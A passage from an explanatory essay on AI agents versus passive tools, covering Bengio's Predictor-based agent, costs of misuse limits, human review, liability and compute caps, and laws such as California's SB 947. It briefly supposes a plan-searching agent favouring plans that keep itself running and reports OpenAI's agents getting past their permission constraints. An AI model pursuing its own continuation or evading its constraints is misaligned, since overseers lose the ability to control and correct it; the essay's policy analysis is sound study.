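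Bengio's planned agent would weigh a safety goal along with the user's goal, but choosing the action most likely to achieve both could still be dangerous. Suppose plan A achieves the user's goal 90 per cent of the time and is safe 90 per cent of the time, while plan B achieves the user's goal 70 per cent of the time and is safe 99.9 per cent of the time. If success and safety are independent, plan A achieves both goals 81 per cent of the time and plan B about 70 per cent. The agent would choose plan A, which is 100 times as likely to be unsafe. To prevent this, the designers would need to set a separate limit on risk.

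Instrumental subgoals could also return. The Predictor would still have no goals, but a program that searched for the most successful plan would favour plans that kept the agent running, unless the safety goal ruled them out.

Searching through many plans also magnifies rare mistakes. Suppose the Predictor judges 999 plans correctly, the best of them scoring 80 per cent, but wrongly gives one dangerous plan 95 per cent. A random choice would land on the dangerous plan once in 1,000 times, but the program would pick it every time because it has the highest score. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that held up under this kind of search would arguably solve the whole problem of making AI do what people intend. They say an imperfect definition is enough for their July paper because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. An agent that searched for plans scoring well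 on that definition would depend on it much more.

Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics would give this agent the same kind of guarantee against unintended goals if developers modify the Predictor's training. The July paper, published three months later, does not include that result and leaves the safety of such agents to future work. Wiblin mentions critics who doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice. Even if the result holds, it would not protect people from a harmful goal that a user chose.

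Chai and Railton regard learning from action as central to intelligence, which also raises some doubt about how capable the agent would be. Bengio's agent could use earlier results to choose its next step, but developers could not train the Predictor by rewarding it for actions that worked, as they do with many of today's agents.

### What the limits cost

Operators can reduce misuse by having the system abstain, restricting who may use it, or requiring a person's approval, but each measure makes the system less useful. Suppose a public service receives 10,000 questions a month about toxic substances, ten of them from people who intend harm. The figures in the table are invented.

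| Arrangement | Harmful questions answered | Legitimate questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 10 | 0 |
| The system refuses the 500 riskiest questions | 2 | 492 |
| Only licensed professionals may ask | 1 | 5,991 |
| A person reviews the 500 riskiest questions | 3 | 42 |

Restricting access prevents the most harm here, but it shuts out most of the farmers, parents and students with good reasons to ask. Human reviewers refuse far fewer of them, but at ten minutes a question they would need 83 hours a month, and they would be too slow for a parent whose child has just swallowed something. The service could give poison-control staff immediate access and make everyone else wait, but this would help the parent only if the staff answered the phone quickly.

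Review also achieves little if the reviewer knows only what the system reports. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an essay on a new employment law in California, asks how meaningful a human decision is when a person checks a machine's work using the machine's own numbers. Mitchell and colleagues defend human control with a case from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. With only one source of information, they would have had much less reason to doubt the warning.

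### Rules that favour tools

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous systems, meaning ones that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control, and they find no clear benefit in giving it up completely. They would allow semi-autonomous systems, with reliable ways for people to override them and better ways to verify that they stay within their limits.

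It is hard to say which systems this would rule out. By late 2026, agents routinely wrote and ran code, often without approval for each step. Whether they were fully autonomous depended on whether their test environment or list of permissions counted as a predefined constraint. OpenAI's agents got past such constraints in July, so a developer might wrongly believe it had built a semi-autonomous system.

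Aguirre would regulate the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence. Developers of systems with all three would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. Developers of capable, general systems that were largely passive would face only ordinary liability, which depends on fault.

Strict liability could change whether a company builds an agent or a tool. Suppose an agent would earn $50 million more than a tool but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, an expected cost of $100 million. If victims could prove fault only one time in five, the company would expect to pay $20 million and would build the agent. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the full $100 million and would build the tool. The incentive weakens if the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Aguirre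 accepts that liability alone cannot prevent large-scale risks, and he also proposes licences and limits on computing power.

Aguirre would begin by limiting the total computation behind any model's output to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the speed to 10²⁰ operations a second. This cap would apply to tools as well as agents, so it would also restrict a very large Predictor. It would also become less effective over time. He cites a study of image-recognition systems in which the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that now needed 100 times the permitted amount would fit under the cap in about five years.

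Aguirre acknowledges that some tools are dangerous, and gives the chainsaw as an example. He also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. One of his suggestions is an oracle that avoids questions about what to do. That restriction would make Bengio's planned agent harder to build, but it would also frustrate a doctor who wanted to know which treatment to choose.

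One objection to favouring tools is that some benefits would arrive later. Aguirre calls slower progress on cures "a real cost", but argues that humanity can wait for safer AI and that almost everyone would still benefit. People who died in the meantime would miss those benefits. Supporters of full autonomy also hope it could correct human errors and help with problems such as climate change and hunger.

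Some AI systems, such as the driverless taxis that Chai and Railton discuss, must make split-second decisions. This is a strong objection to requiring human approval for every action, but a weaker one to Aguirre's plan, which would exempt narrow systems such as cars from strict liability.

A national ban is also hard to enforce, because developers can often avoid it by moving abroad. Aguirre therefore wants the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence, with limits on computing power that each could verify. He thinks this is feasible because only a few companies make the specialised chips.

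### What governments have done

Some official measures limit AI to being a tool for particular decisions. In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the employment law SmarterArticles discusses. From July 2027, employers there may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output before anyone acts on it. Another California measure, SB 903, would let an AI score a screening questionnaire but not decide what the score means, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026). By contrast, Utah allows Doctronic to renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

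The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems mainly by risk. Aguirre objects that the Act exempts military AI and does not treat artificial general intelligence as an unacceptable risk.

In the United States, proposals in Congress would go further than California's rules. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Bengio similarly asks AI companies not to let AI systems they cannot trust design the next generation. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves called for greater oversight.

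Senator Mark Warner's bill would regulate agents without trying to replace them. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents operate like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. If the registry worked, people would probably be more willing to use agents, including for jobs a tool could do.
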